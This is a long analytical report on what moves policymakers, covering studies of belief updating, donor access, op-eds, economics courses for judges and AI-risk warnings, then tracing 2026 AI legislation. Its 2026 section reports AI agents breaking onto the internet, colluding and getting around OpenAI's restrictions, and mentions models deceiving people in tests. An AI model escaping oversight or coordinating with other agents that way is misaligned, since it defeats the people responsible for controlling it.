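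The participants changed their estimates more after good news than after equally strong bad news, whereas someone following Bayes' rule would change them equally. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the new results and 1 means adopting them outright, they gave good news 0.17 more weight. The gap fell to 0.08, and was no longer statistically significant, when Vivalt and Coville dropped the many answers that fell outside that scale. Participants also seemed to pay too little attention to margins of error, though this result was less certain. Vivalt and Coville calculated that after six typical studies, a person with both biases would expect an effect 9% larger than the evidence justified and have a range of likely values that was 31% too narrow.

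The evidence also changed how people divided real money. In another part of the survey, 308 participants split a fund between cash grants to families, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. Seeing results that were one percentage point better raised the share they gave to cash grants by 7.1 points, and seeing wider margins of error lowered it by 8.4 points.

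If officials treat news about AI the same way, a company's reassuring test results will persuade them more easily than equally sound but alarming ones. But good news in this study meant that a government programme works, and advocates also bring that kind of news when they say a safety rule would succeed. The officials started out more optimistic about the programmes than the researchers did, and more certain of their views, although they knew less about the programmes. That suggests an adviser will find it easier to persuade officials to adopt a new programme than to talk them out of one.

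### Donors and meetings with Congress

Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested whether political donors get better meetings with congressional officials. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, was seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical. It emailed the offices of 191 House members, all from one party, who had not yet co-sponsored the bill. The email asked each office to meet about a dozen CREDO members from the district, all of whom had given money to political campaigns. For a random third of the offices, the email called them "local campaign donors". For the others, it called them "local constituents" and was otherwise the same.

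| Most senior person at the meeting | Described as constituents (127 offices) | Described as donors (64 offices) |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Member or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The word "donors" had little effect on whether a group got a meeting, but a large effect on whom it met. A gap as large as the one for members and chiefs of staff would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But that gap is between eight offices and three, so the true ratio could be well above or below the fivefold difference in the table. The email did not say that anyone had given money to that member, and large donors who know a politician personally probably get at least as much access.

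The better meetings did not visibly help the bill. Nine members co-sponsored it during the experiment, in equal proportions from the two groups, and some of them had never answered the request. Congress did not vote on the bill. With so few co-sponsors, the experiment could not have detected a moderate effect, so it provides evidence about access but almost none about votes.

Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez ran a different test in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?* They measured how municipalities in five large states responded to public records requests and found no evidence that donors got more access. Both results can be right, because the law obliges a town to answer a records request, whereas a chief of staff can refuse any meeting and has few free hours.

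The finding about Congress applies to both sides of the AI debate, since each has wealthy donors. Critics can fairly say that some of the advocates' access may come from their backers' money rather than their expertise. But alarming news can also lead to access, as it did when lawmakers dropped in on Soares in 2026.

### Newspaper opinion articles

Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, tested five real op-eds that argued for libertarian positions, such as a flat income tax. They recruited 3,571 members of the public through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, and 2,181 professionals, including congressional staff, journalists, academics and financiers. Each person read one randomly chosen op-ed or none, then answered questions on all the topics.

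The table gives each article's immediate effect on its own topic, in standard deviations. (One standard deviation is roughly the distance between a typical person and someone more libertarian than five people out of six.)

| Article's subject | Public | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Railway spending | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Climate change | 0.28 | Not tested |
| Flat tax | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Veterans' health care | 0.65 | 0.15 |
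| Wall Street | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Average | 0.52 | 0.28 |

If half of the public agreed with an author beforehand, about 70% would agree after reading. Among professionals, agreement rose by about 12 points. Democrats and Republicans moved in the same direction, though Democrats moved somewhat less. About half of the effect remained after ten days. Among the public, it had barely faded further by day 30, when the study ended. Coppock and colleagues did not question the professionals again after day ten.

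These figures are probably an upper limit on what an opinion article can do. The researchers showed participants the article without any opposing reply, whereas newspaper readers skip most articles and come across opposing ones. The professionals were also an unusual group, because the researchers had emailed more than 32,000 people to find them. Coppock and colleagues estimated that even a widely read article reaches about 0.2% of American adults. If it changes the minds of a tenth of them, national opinion moves by 0.02 percentage points. The researchers put the cost at between 50 cents and $3 for each mind changed, which is cheap for a think tank, but changing national opinion this way would be slow. An article could matter much more if it reached a committee chair's staff.

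The authors had an interest in the result, because the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, employed two of the three. Cato also paid the participants, and its scholars wrote four of the five articles. It published 944 opinion articles in 2015, so a finding that they changed nobody's mind would have embarrassed it. However, Cato agreed in advance to publication whatever the outcome, the authors registered most of their analysis beforehand, and the data are public. *Errata*, a later list of ten corrections, changes several numbers but no conclusions. Readers can check the study without trusting Cato, although Cato's interest may still have influenced which question the authors asked.

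### Economics courses for judges

Researchers have enough records to measure the effects of one funded programme that taught officials a way of thinking. In 1976 the legal scholar Henry Manne began running intensive economics courses for American federal judges, and almost half of those judges had attended by 1999. Corporations and conservative funders such as the Olin Foundation supported the courses, according to Tech Deeps' *Manne seminars* (2019), a blog's copy of a news article.

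Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, compared each judge's decisions before and after the course. This comparison removes the influence of lasting traits, such as the party of the president who appointed the judge. They also compared judges who attended with others in the same regional court in the same year, to remove trends that affected everyone. The Intercept (2018) reported that the researchers obtained full attendance records from George Mason University and matched them to 380,000 appeals court cases and a million criminal sentences.

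Judges may still have signed up just as their views were changing anyway. Ash and colleagues argue that this was not a serious problem, because the courses attracted judges of all backgrounds, often had more applicants than places, and admitted people in the order they applied. That is weaker protection than a lottery, since the judges still chose when to apply. But a graph of their votes against labour and environmental agencies shows a sudden rise after attendance, which a slow change of outlook would not produce.

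After the course, judges used more economic language in their opinions, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and gave harsher criminal sentences. In a 2017 draft, Ash and colleagues estimated the difference in sentences at 20%, or ten months, after a Supreme Court ruling gave judges more discretion. In a later draft, they also reported more conservative rulings in economic cases and more lenient ones in antitrust cases. Neither result appears in the abstract of the published article, so they deserve less confidence than the rest.

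The ideas also spread to judges who had not taken the course. Appeals courts assign judges to cases largely at random, so some of them sat with judges who had attended. In a working paper, Ash and colleagues found that those who did also used more economic language in later opinions. This is a small, measured example of the process that Keynes and Hayek described, though it took years rather than decades.

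The courses show how a funder can benefit without corrupting anyone. Companies that dislike regulation helped pay for them, and the judges later ruled against regulators more often. But the judges also imposed longer sentences, which did not obviously benefit the companies. Most likely, the judges sincerely accepted the general idea that people respond to costs and penalties, and applied it wherever it seemed to fit. The data can't show whether they became better judges.

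AI policy fellowships resemble the courses in that private donors pay to bring a set of ideas into government. The comparison is useful but inexact, because federal judges serve for life and decide cases themselves, while a fellow in a congressional office advises an elected official. The judges also had years of earlier decisions on record. A fellow often arrives with firm views but no similar record, so a researcher would find it hard to separate what the programme taught from what the fellow already believed.

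### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Lennard's complaint that talk of apocalypse distracts from present harms is common. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay that disputes the complaint, quotes an editorial in which *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract people from present harms in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first used 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Except for a control group that read nothing, participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI wiping out humanity, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. All participants then rated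 how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the later experiments they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

Headlines about extinction raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about present harms, and in the first experiment, readers rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those too. Whether or not they had read the headlines, participants thought present harms were more likely than extinction.

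One result did support the complaint. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions across the three experiments. With that many tests, three or four would look significant at the usual 5% level even if the headlines had no effects. After a correction for this, the result was borderline, and in the larger third experiment the difference was small and in the opposite direction.

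*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, cited the finding as proof that the complaint is false. It added that Hoes had called the extinction scenario "sci-fi doom", so any bias was probably against the safety camp. The point about bias is reasonable, but the experiments do not refute the whole complaint, because they measured only how people felt a few minutes after reading headlines. Legislatures have a fixed number of hearing days and newspapers have a fixed amount of space. Talk of extinction could use these up without making voters any less worried about algorithmic bias. To test that, researchers would have to count hearings, articles and grants before and after extinction became a prominent topic.

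Talk of extinction may also be a poor way to get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI and reported that public concern rises more when they are about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and can't connect extinction to their own lives. The researchers work for advocacy, campaign and policy organisations that want the public to engage with AI policy. This gives them good reason to want accurate answers about what works, but also some reason to favour the broad public campaigns such organisations run.

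Coxon's warning of extinction caused a stir in Congress, which complicates their conclusion. Message tests leave out what made the warning newsworthy, such as a researcher giving up a job to deliver it, so they may predict responses to an advertisement better than responses to a resignation.

### ControlAI's briefings

No published trial has tested whether briefing legislators about AI risk changes what they do. The closest thing to such a test is the record of ControlAI, a campaign group that asks British politicians to support binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. By May 2025 the group said it had briefed more than 70 members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies, and by December more than 100 had publicly backed its campaign.

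These numbers show that the group can get meetings and signatures, but without a control group they don't show how many politicians it persuaded. Politicians who already worried about AI were more likely to accept a meeting, and some of those who signed might have done so after a single email. News about AI also grew more alarming over the same months, which could have raised support without any briefings. Politicians give up little by signing, and the group has a strong incentive to publicise its successes.

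ControlAI could learn more about its influence with little extra effort, because it can't meet everyone at once. It could, for example, list 300 politicians it has not yet approached, then invite a randomly chosen half this spring and the other half next spring. The difference between the two groups in signatures, parliamentary questions and votes over the intervening year would be a fair estimate of the invitations' effect. An industry group that briefs politicians against regulation could do the same.

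### Rare effects, agendas and votes

Even a good trial of this kind could miss the most important effects. Suppose a briefing has no effect on 99 legislators out of 100 but turns the other one into a sponsor who spends ten years on the issue. If researchers briefed a random half of the 435 members of the House, they would expect about two such converts. A few members of the other half would probably take up the issue for their own reasons, so the difference between the halves would look like chance. An advocate could therefore have great influence and still have an average effect close to zero. Experiments are even less useful when a decision depends on one person, as it did when Sachs took Einstein's letter to Roosevelt.

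In most of these experiments, the researchers also choose the topic, put it in front of everyone and measure opinions about it. In politics, much of the contest is over which topics get any attention, and a message that reaches the whole country leaves no control group. Researchers then need an event that happened to keep the message from some people. *Tabloid Media Campaigns and Public Opinion* uses one from England, where people on Merseyside have boycotted the country's most widely read newspaper for more than 30 years. The study compares how attitudes to Europe changed there and in other northern counties, and finds that a sustained newspaper campaign affected public opinion over the long run, an effect that a month-long experiment would miss because it builds up over decades.

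Changing people's opinions is also not enough to change the law. Most Americans already tell pollsters that they want AI safety rules, so persuading more of them may not make Congress act. Equally persuasive briefings to legislators can have very different effects on a bill's chances, depending on how close it already is to having enough votes. For example, if a Senate bill needs 60 votes and has 55 certain ones, and ten undecided senators each have an independent 30% chance of supporting it, it has a 15% chance of reaching 60. If briefings raise each undecided senator's chance to 40%, the bill's chance rises to 37%. With only 52 certain votes, the same briefings would raise the bill's chance from about 0.2% to just over 1%.

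## AI letters, books and resignations, and what governments did next

Since 2023, people who fear advanced AI have published open letters, a magazine article, a scenario, a bestseller and several resignation posts, and governments have sometimes acted soon afterwards. This section calls a link between a text and a decision documented if an official cited the text or someone recorded the official's reaction to it. A link is plausible if the official probably knew of the text and the timing fits. A link is unsupported if the only evidence is the order of events, or if better evidence points to another cause.

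### The warnings of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published an open letter to AI companies. The signers, who included Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, asked the companies to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. If the companies refused, the signers wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium". No company paused, and governments did not impose a moratorium.

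On 17 April, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act replied with their own letter. They thought parts of the original letter were alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed political attention, and they promised rules for the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The original letter's effect on what they said is documented, but its effect on the Act is only plausible, because EU governments had already agreed in 2022 that the law should cover general-purpose AI, and ChatGPT's sudden success gave lawmakers another reason to act.

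American politicians returned to the letter in 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting construction of AI data centres and repeated its line about a moratorium in their announcement. They probably already wanted the policy and found the quotation useful.

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought six months was far too little, so he did not sign the pause letter. In an article for *TIME* on 29 March 2023, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The next day Peter Doocy, a Fox News reporter, quoted his prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" at a White House briefing, and people in the room laughed. The press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, replied that the government already had a process for dealing with the risks of AI.

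Yudkowsky's argument reached the White House within a day, but nobody has shown that it changed anything there. No evidence supports the claim that he caused President Joe Biden's executive order on AI that October. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, which is very different from what Yudkowsky had asked for.

The Center for AI Safety had more success with a one-sentence statement, published on 30 May 2023, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Within days Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, wrote that his government was looking at it very carefully. On 7 June he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. In a speech on 26 October he read the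 statement out and announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models.

Sunak mentioned the statement in his October speech, but his government had begun acting on AI before the statement came out. In April it had promised £100 million for a taskforce on AI models, which the investor Ian Hogarth was later appointed to run, and on 24 May Sunak had met the heads of the same three companies. The official account of that meeting already mentioned existential threats. The statement may have made a summit easier to justify, but the meeting with the companies explains the summit at least as well. Sunak also said in the October speech that Britain would not rush to regulate.

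Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read out the same sentence in her annual address to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023. She proposed an international panel of experts on AI, modelled on the one for climate change. Again, the quotation is documented, and its influence on her proposal is plausible. But the Commission had put forward her main AI policy, the AI Act, two years before the sentence was written.

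### *AI 2027* and the vice president

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and, in one of two endings, kill everyone. In May, Vice President J.D. Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it and that he worried about such things. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

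Few warnings can be shown to have reached someone as senior as Vance. He had told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and the administration kept to that course after he read *AI 2027*. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 mostly aimed to remove regulation and build data centres, although it also called for research into how AI models work and for tests of the most dangerous ones. In December Trump signed an order against state AI laws.

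Vance is documented as having read the scenario, but there is no evidence that it affected policy. It may even have strengthened his reason for refusing a pause, since it describes a close race with China. Lists of influential texts seldom include cases like this one, because no policy change followed.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In their September 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that any company that builds a superintelligent machine with current methods will cause human extinction. They ask governments to stop all such work by international agreement.

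Representative Brad Sherman held up the book at a congressional hearing and recommended it, saying that AI companies were not focused on the problem it described. He had already warned in a 2007 speech that clever computers would help to build cleverer ones, and had called engineered intelligence more explosive than the spread of nuclear weapons. Soares's later work with him on a research bill therefore looks like the help that Hall and Deardorff describe rather than persuasion.

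Mowshowitz writes that the book convinced Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, of the danger of extinction, and that this prepared Casar and others to react to the events of 2026. This is weak evidence of the book's influence, because Mowshowitz does not quote Casar or say how he knows this, and he has long shared the authors' fears.

On 3 September 2026 Casar and Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. In the announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, they cited AI systems at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that had broken into other companies' computers, and the three companies' promises to stop if they could not operate safely. Neither mentioned the book there. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders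 floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

Sanders had reached his view by the spring. In late April he hosted a panel on the existential threat of AI with Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and cited Hinton and Bengio. Bender and Hanna (2026), two critics of such warnings, discussed the panel in their podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* with Nathalie Maréchal, who works on technology policy in Washington. Maréchal had asked around about what changed Sanders's mind, and nobody seemed to know.

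Like the book, the bill proposes a permanent ban and seeks an international agreement. But the Future of Life Institute had also called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, and Sanders knew of that statement, so the resemblance can't show where the idea came from. It is only plausible that the book influenced the bill through Casar. An interview in which Casar said when he read the book and what he did afterward would resolve much of the uncertainty.

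Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence broadly as any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a wide range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, as well as any system able to overthrow the government. Developers of other advanced systems would have to pause until a new cabinet department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The bill would also ban systems with warning signs such as the ability to deceive humans, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Some existing models have deceived people in tests, so the ban might reach further than its title suggests.

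Casar and Sanders introduced the bill on 23 September, according to *Press Releases* from Congressman Greg Casar's office. It did not yet have a number, and the Republican Congress had little interest in it. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again.

### The sequence of 2026

OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 21 July. More than 1,000 AI agents had found a way onto the internet, sent each other tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get around OpenAI's restrictions, and the company took almost two weeks to notice.

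Two days later Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow them or shut them down, and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). Lieu named the break-in as his reason for the bill. Moran had already asked about the risks of AI systems that do AI research at a House hearing in June 2025, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. At the same hearing another Republican, Dusty Johnson, suspected that the testimony had scared many of the committee's members.

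Representative Jay Obernolte introduced an amended version of his FRONTIER Act on the same day as Lieu, according to The Stanford Review. The break-in may have hurried him, but an earlier version of the bill must already have existed.

In an open letter published on 28 July, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of rival AI companies asked the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" AI development, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was among them. On 10 August Sanders cited the letter when he asked Amodei, Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg to pause work on new models, according to Business Standard's *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*. This is a documented use of the letter, though by a senator who already agreed with it. Casar and other House Democrats wrote to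 OpenAI and Anthropic the same day to ask about the break-ins. Trump had complained three days earlier that Congress wanted to regulate the industry "out of business".

METR and another AI safety group, Redwood Research, published a 91-page investigation of the OpenAI incident on 26 August. When Sanders and Casar announced their bill a week later, they quoted agent-to-agent messages that investigators had found, including "We should obey collective". They very likely took the messages from the investigation, directly or through the press.

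Jacob Coxon, 27, posted his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years working there and at OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were racing towards superintelligence, that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that their executives hid this fear behind sensible phrases in the press. Hajdari's *'A gamble with our lives'* describes Coxon's suggestion that avoiding a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI models.

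Members of Congress reacted within two days. Representative Ro Khanna called for a new regulatory agency, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, proposed a special session on AI, according to the Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI. In his letter to Altman, he gave the Hugging Face incident as the reason, Scripps News reported. Coxon plausibly also played a role, because the incident was seven weeks old by then.

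On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urging the government and the leading companies to jointly limit the speed of AI development. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it within hours. Two days later Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, demanded immediate action in line with what "leading AI voices" were saying about slowing down. The Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, replied that the companies could slow down voluntarily and that a moratorium would give China the lead. WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reports both remarks.

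Senators Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. But most members of Congress were about to leave Washington until after the November elections. By 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the window for acting before the elections was "essentially shut".

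Trump was the one person who could have acted on the year's most famous warning without Congress, but he never accepted the case for a slowdown. He said that a "strong and smart" president was the only guardrail the country needed. On 22 September he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever won superintelligence would win. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that he announced plans for an "AI Force" and an AI czar around the same time.

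That autumn a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents. Kokotajlo testified with Chris Painter of METR, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and two others, and Hawley showed a slide about Hugging Face. Mowshowitz quotes an observer, clearly sympathetic to the witnesses, who reported that one senator asked whether to make it illegal for AI systems to improve themselves. The break-in was the main subject, so it is the documented cause of the hearing. Kokotajlo's reputation from writing *AI 2027* probably helped him get a seat.

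### Why this resignation and not the others

Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but Coxon's post reached a far larger audience, according to the Fortune article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). More than 100 million people or accounts viewed Coxon's post within days. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about one million in two days.

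Lichtenberg thinks existing hostility to the industry explains much of the gap, because an angry public was ready to believe the worst about the companies that build data centres. When Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI, data centres were not a political issue. Polls show that most Americans turned against them in February and March 2026, and by September at least 71% opposed having one nearby.

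Lichtenberg also suggests an "availability cascade" as an explanation. This is Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, and a small accident, such as which accounts share a post first, can start one. If that is what happened, the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right.

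Coxon's thread is the best available explanation of when lawmakers began paying attention, because their attention jumped only after it appeared. Neither public hostility nor the break-ins can explain the timing alone. The public had disliked data centres for six months, yet the July letter, with more than 1,100 signatures, had no similar effect. The break-ins had been public knowledge since July, but Irwin still found Congress busy with other things on 4 September. The thread probably would have failed without the hostility and the break-ins. In 2023, Coxon would have been writing for a public still amazed by ChatGPT.

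The posts differed in other ways. Leike complained about safety taking "a backseat to shiny products", while Coxon wrote about everyone dying. Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Coxon also had a newspaper interview ready. Only one of the handful of cases was a great success, so nobody can say which of these differences mattered most.

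Lieu's bill, Obernolte's, Klobuchar's and the Sanders-Casar ban were all public or under negotiation before 8 September. A bipartisan group of ten House members cited the escaped agents when they asked their leaders in September to speed up AI bills. On this evidence, the incidents did more than any writer to prompt proposals, while Coxon got more people to look at them.

Company leaders probably influenced Jeffries too, since he pointed to them. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, so the resignation may have affected Jeffries partly through Amodei. But Amodei had signed the July letter before Coxon was publicly known. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, offer the less flattering explanation that Anthropic and OpenAI were spending money so fast that a slowdown might suit them. That is possible, and an agreement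 among rivals to slow down deserves suspicion in any industry, but the companies' spending doesn't explain why employees who had no control over it signed first.

### Was it a coordinated campaign?

The Stanford Review calls the use of the break-in, the *Pacing the Frontier* letter and Coxon's resignation a "premeditated effort". The allegation mixes planning, which is normal in politics, with deception, which would be a reason to distrust the people involved.

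There is good evidence that the launch of Coxon's thread was planned. The Wall Street Journal published its interview with him at 7:46 pm, and his thread appeared at 8:04. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, but three well-known accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes. They belonged to Kokotajlo, Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode AI, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network.

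The quick sharing alone would not prove much, because the advocates could have found the thread through the newspaper's story. But Coxon himself has confirmed much of this. In *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a Wall Street Journal profile in Hindustan Times, he says he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and members of the AI safety community. Those people then spread his statements.

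The case that one network also ran the events of July and August is weaker. Encode AI links two of them, since it helped organise the July letter and its general counsel was among the first to share Coxon's thread. Guidelight AI Standards, the other non-profit behind the letter, has leaders who have worked for effective altruist organisations or given to the same political committee as Anthropic's allies. METR and Redwood Research have many such ties. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power* also reports grants from a fund associated with Jaan Tallinn, including $516,000 for Encode AI and more than $2 million for Kokotajlo's group in 2025. Tallinn also led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021.

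The evidence shows that many of these people know and pay each other, but not that anyone directed the sequence of events. Amuse on X, which argues that the events were coordinated, concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without help from any campaigner, and people who had feared such an event for years would have written letters and reports about it even without a common plan.

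A single campaign would also have had a clearer demand. Amodei wanted companies and government to control the pace, Coxon suggested that a temporary ban might be necessary, and Sanders wanted a permanent one. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised Sanders and Casar but declined to endorse their ban because it preferred "a more measured approach". The timing was also poor for getting a law through Congress, since members went home to campaign about a week later. But this is only weak evidence against a single campaign, because one aimed at the elections would have chosen September.

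Deception would require more, for example that Coxon did not believe his warning, that someone paid him to give it, or that he lied about who had helped him. The evidence is mainly about the last of these. A communications firm called DEY. Ideas + Influence, which has worked for Yudkowsky, tried to book an interview for Coxon on 9 September, according to a Pirate Wires investigation summarised in Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*. But Coxon replied "Not at all" when Bret Baier of Fox News asked whether he had worked with third parties on his campaign.

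Coxon gave the Washington Post a narrower denial, saying he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it. The blogger Althouse (2026), in *I'm real and these are my real beliefs*, called this evasive. The denial is consistent with an email sent the day after the post. His answer to Baier, "Not at all", is harder to defend if the question was as broad as Pirate Wires reports, because he has since described taking advice from the safety community. Neither he nor the firm immediately answered Pirate Wires. At the least, he gave television viewers a misleadingly simple account of how his message reached them.

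The evidence on Coxon's beliefs, however, suggests that he was sincere. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, accuses the movement of orchestrating the publicity but thinks Coxon's fear is heartfelt, and notes that he left two months before his shares in the company vested. The Hindustan Times profile places Coxon in London's rationalist community as a young man, and Goertzel believes that he feared AI before he joined either company. That background undermines the picture of an ordinary engineer who suddenly became afraid. It also suggests that he had held these views for years, which makes it unlikely that he made them up for the occasion.

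Claims that Anthropic arranged the resignation to burden its competitors are unsupported. Coxon accused Anthropic by name of acting irresponsibly, and he says the decision to resign was his own. Anthropic says its safety work is genuine. The Stanford Review prints no reply from anyone it accuses, which is a serious fault in an investigation based on personal ties.

Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* dismisses the whole charge, arguing that no fake grassroots campaign could get 100 million views in a day. That is a fair point about the size of the response, but a few organisers can start something that millions of people then spread sincerely. The same article reports that, on the other side, a marketing agency working for Build American AI, the non-profit sister of Leading the Future, offered influencers deals such as $5,000 a video to present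 Chinese AI as a threat. Build American AI also paid a contractor that used AI-generated "journalists" to attack the industry's critics. Leading the Future replied that an outside vendor had used the fake journalists without its knowledge and that it had ended the contract. If the influencers hid who was paying them, that would be clearer deception than anything critics have found in the launch of Coxon's thread.

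Industry saw the same opportunity. On 9 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that "the AI policy window is open, for now" and that the company intended to use it. Kingdon's framework would class both Lehane and the advocates as policy entrepreneurs.

### What became binding

Most of the official responses were letters, hearings and bills that had not passed, so they had no legal force. In June 2026, before the break-in, the letter and the resignation, Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary process for sharing new models with the government.

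| Official response | Text linked to it | Strength of the link | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| European lawmakers' reply, 2023 | Pause letter | Documented | None |
| EU rules for general-purpose AI | Pause letter | Plausible | Binding since August 2025 |
| Biden's executive order, 2023 | Yudkowsky's *TIME* article | Unsupported | Binding until Trump revoked it |
| Britain's AI Safety Institute | Extinction statement | Documented as a justification, plausible as a cause | No power to regulate |
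| AI Action Plan, 2025 | *AI 2027* | Unsupported | Guidance to agencies |
| Sanders-Casar bill | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Plausible | None unless it passes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | None, the break-in prompted it | Documented for the break-in | None unless it passes |
| Sanders's August call for a pause | *Pacing the Frontier* | Documented | None |
| Hawley's investigation | Coxon's thread | Plausible | Sets no rules |
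| California's executive order, September 2026 | Coxon's thread | Plausible | Binding on state agencies |

California went furthest in the weeks after Coxon's thread. In mid-September Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The timing makes Coxon's influence plausible, but the legislature had already passed the law, and Newsom was one of several possible presidential candidates who wanted to look serious about AI that month. In response to the break-ins, California's attorney general also served OpenAI with a subpoena, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. These actions put more pressure on companies than a hearing does, because a company must answer a subpoena.

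The strictest rules in the table are in the EU's AI Act, which allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The pause letter reached the Act's drafters in spring 2023, while they were still deciding how to treat general-purpose models and before most voters had heard of the question. Coxon reached far more people in 2026, but by then both parties, the president and the companies had begun to take sides.

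## Funded fellows, think tanks, official posts and sponsored bills in AI policy

An adviser inside a senator's office can influence a bill without publishing anything. Since 2023, reporters have reported that donors who fear advanced AI paid for advisers in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Grant pages, tax filings and staff biographies are good evidence of who paid whom and who worked where, but not of what anyone changed, because offices keep their drafts and internal advice private.

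### Politico's report on the Horizon fellows

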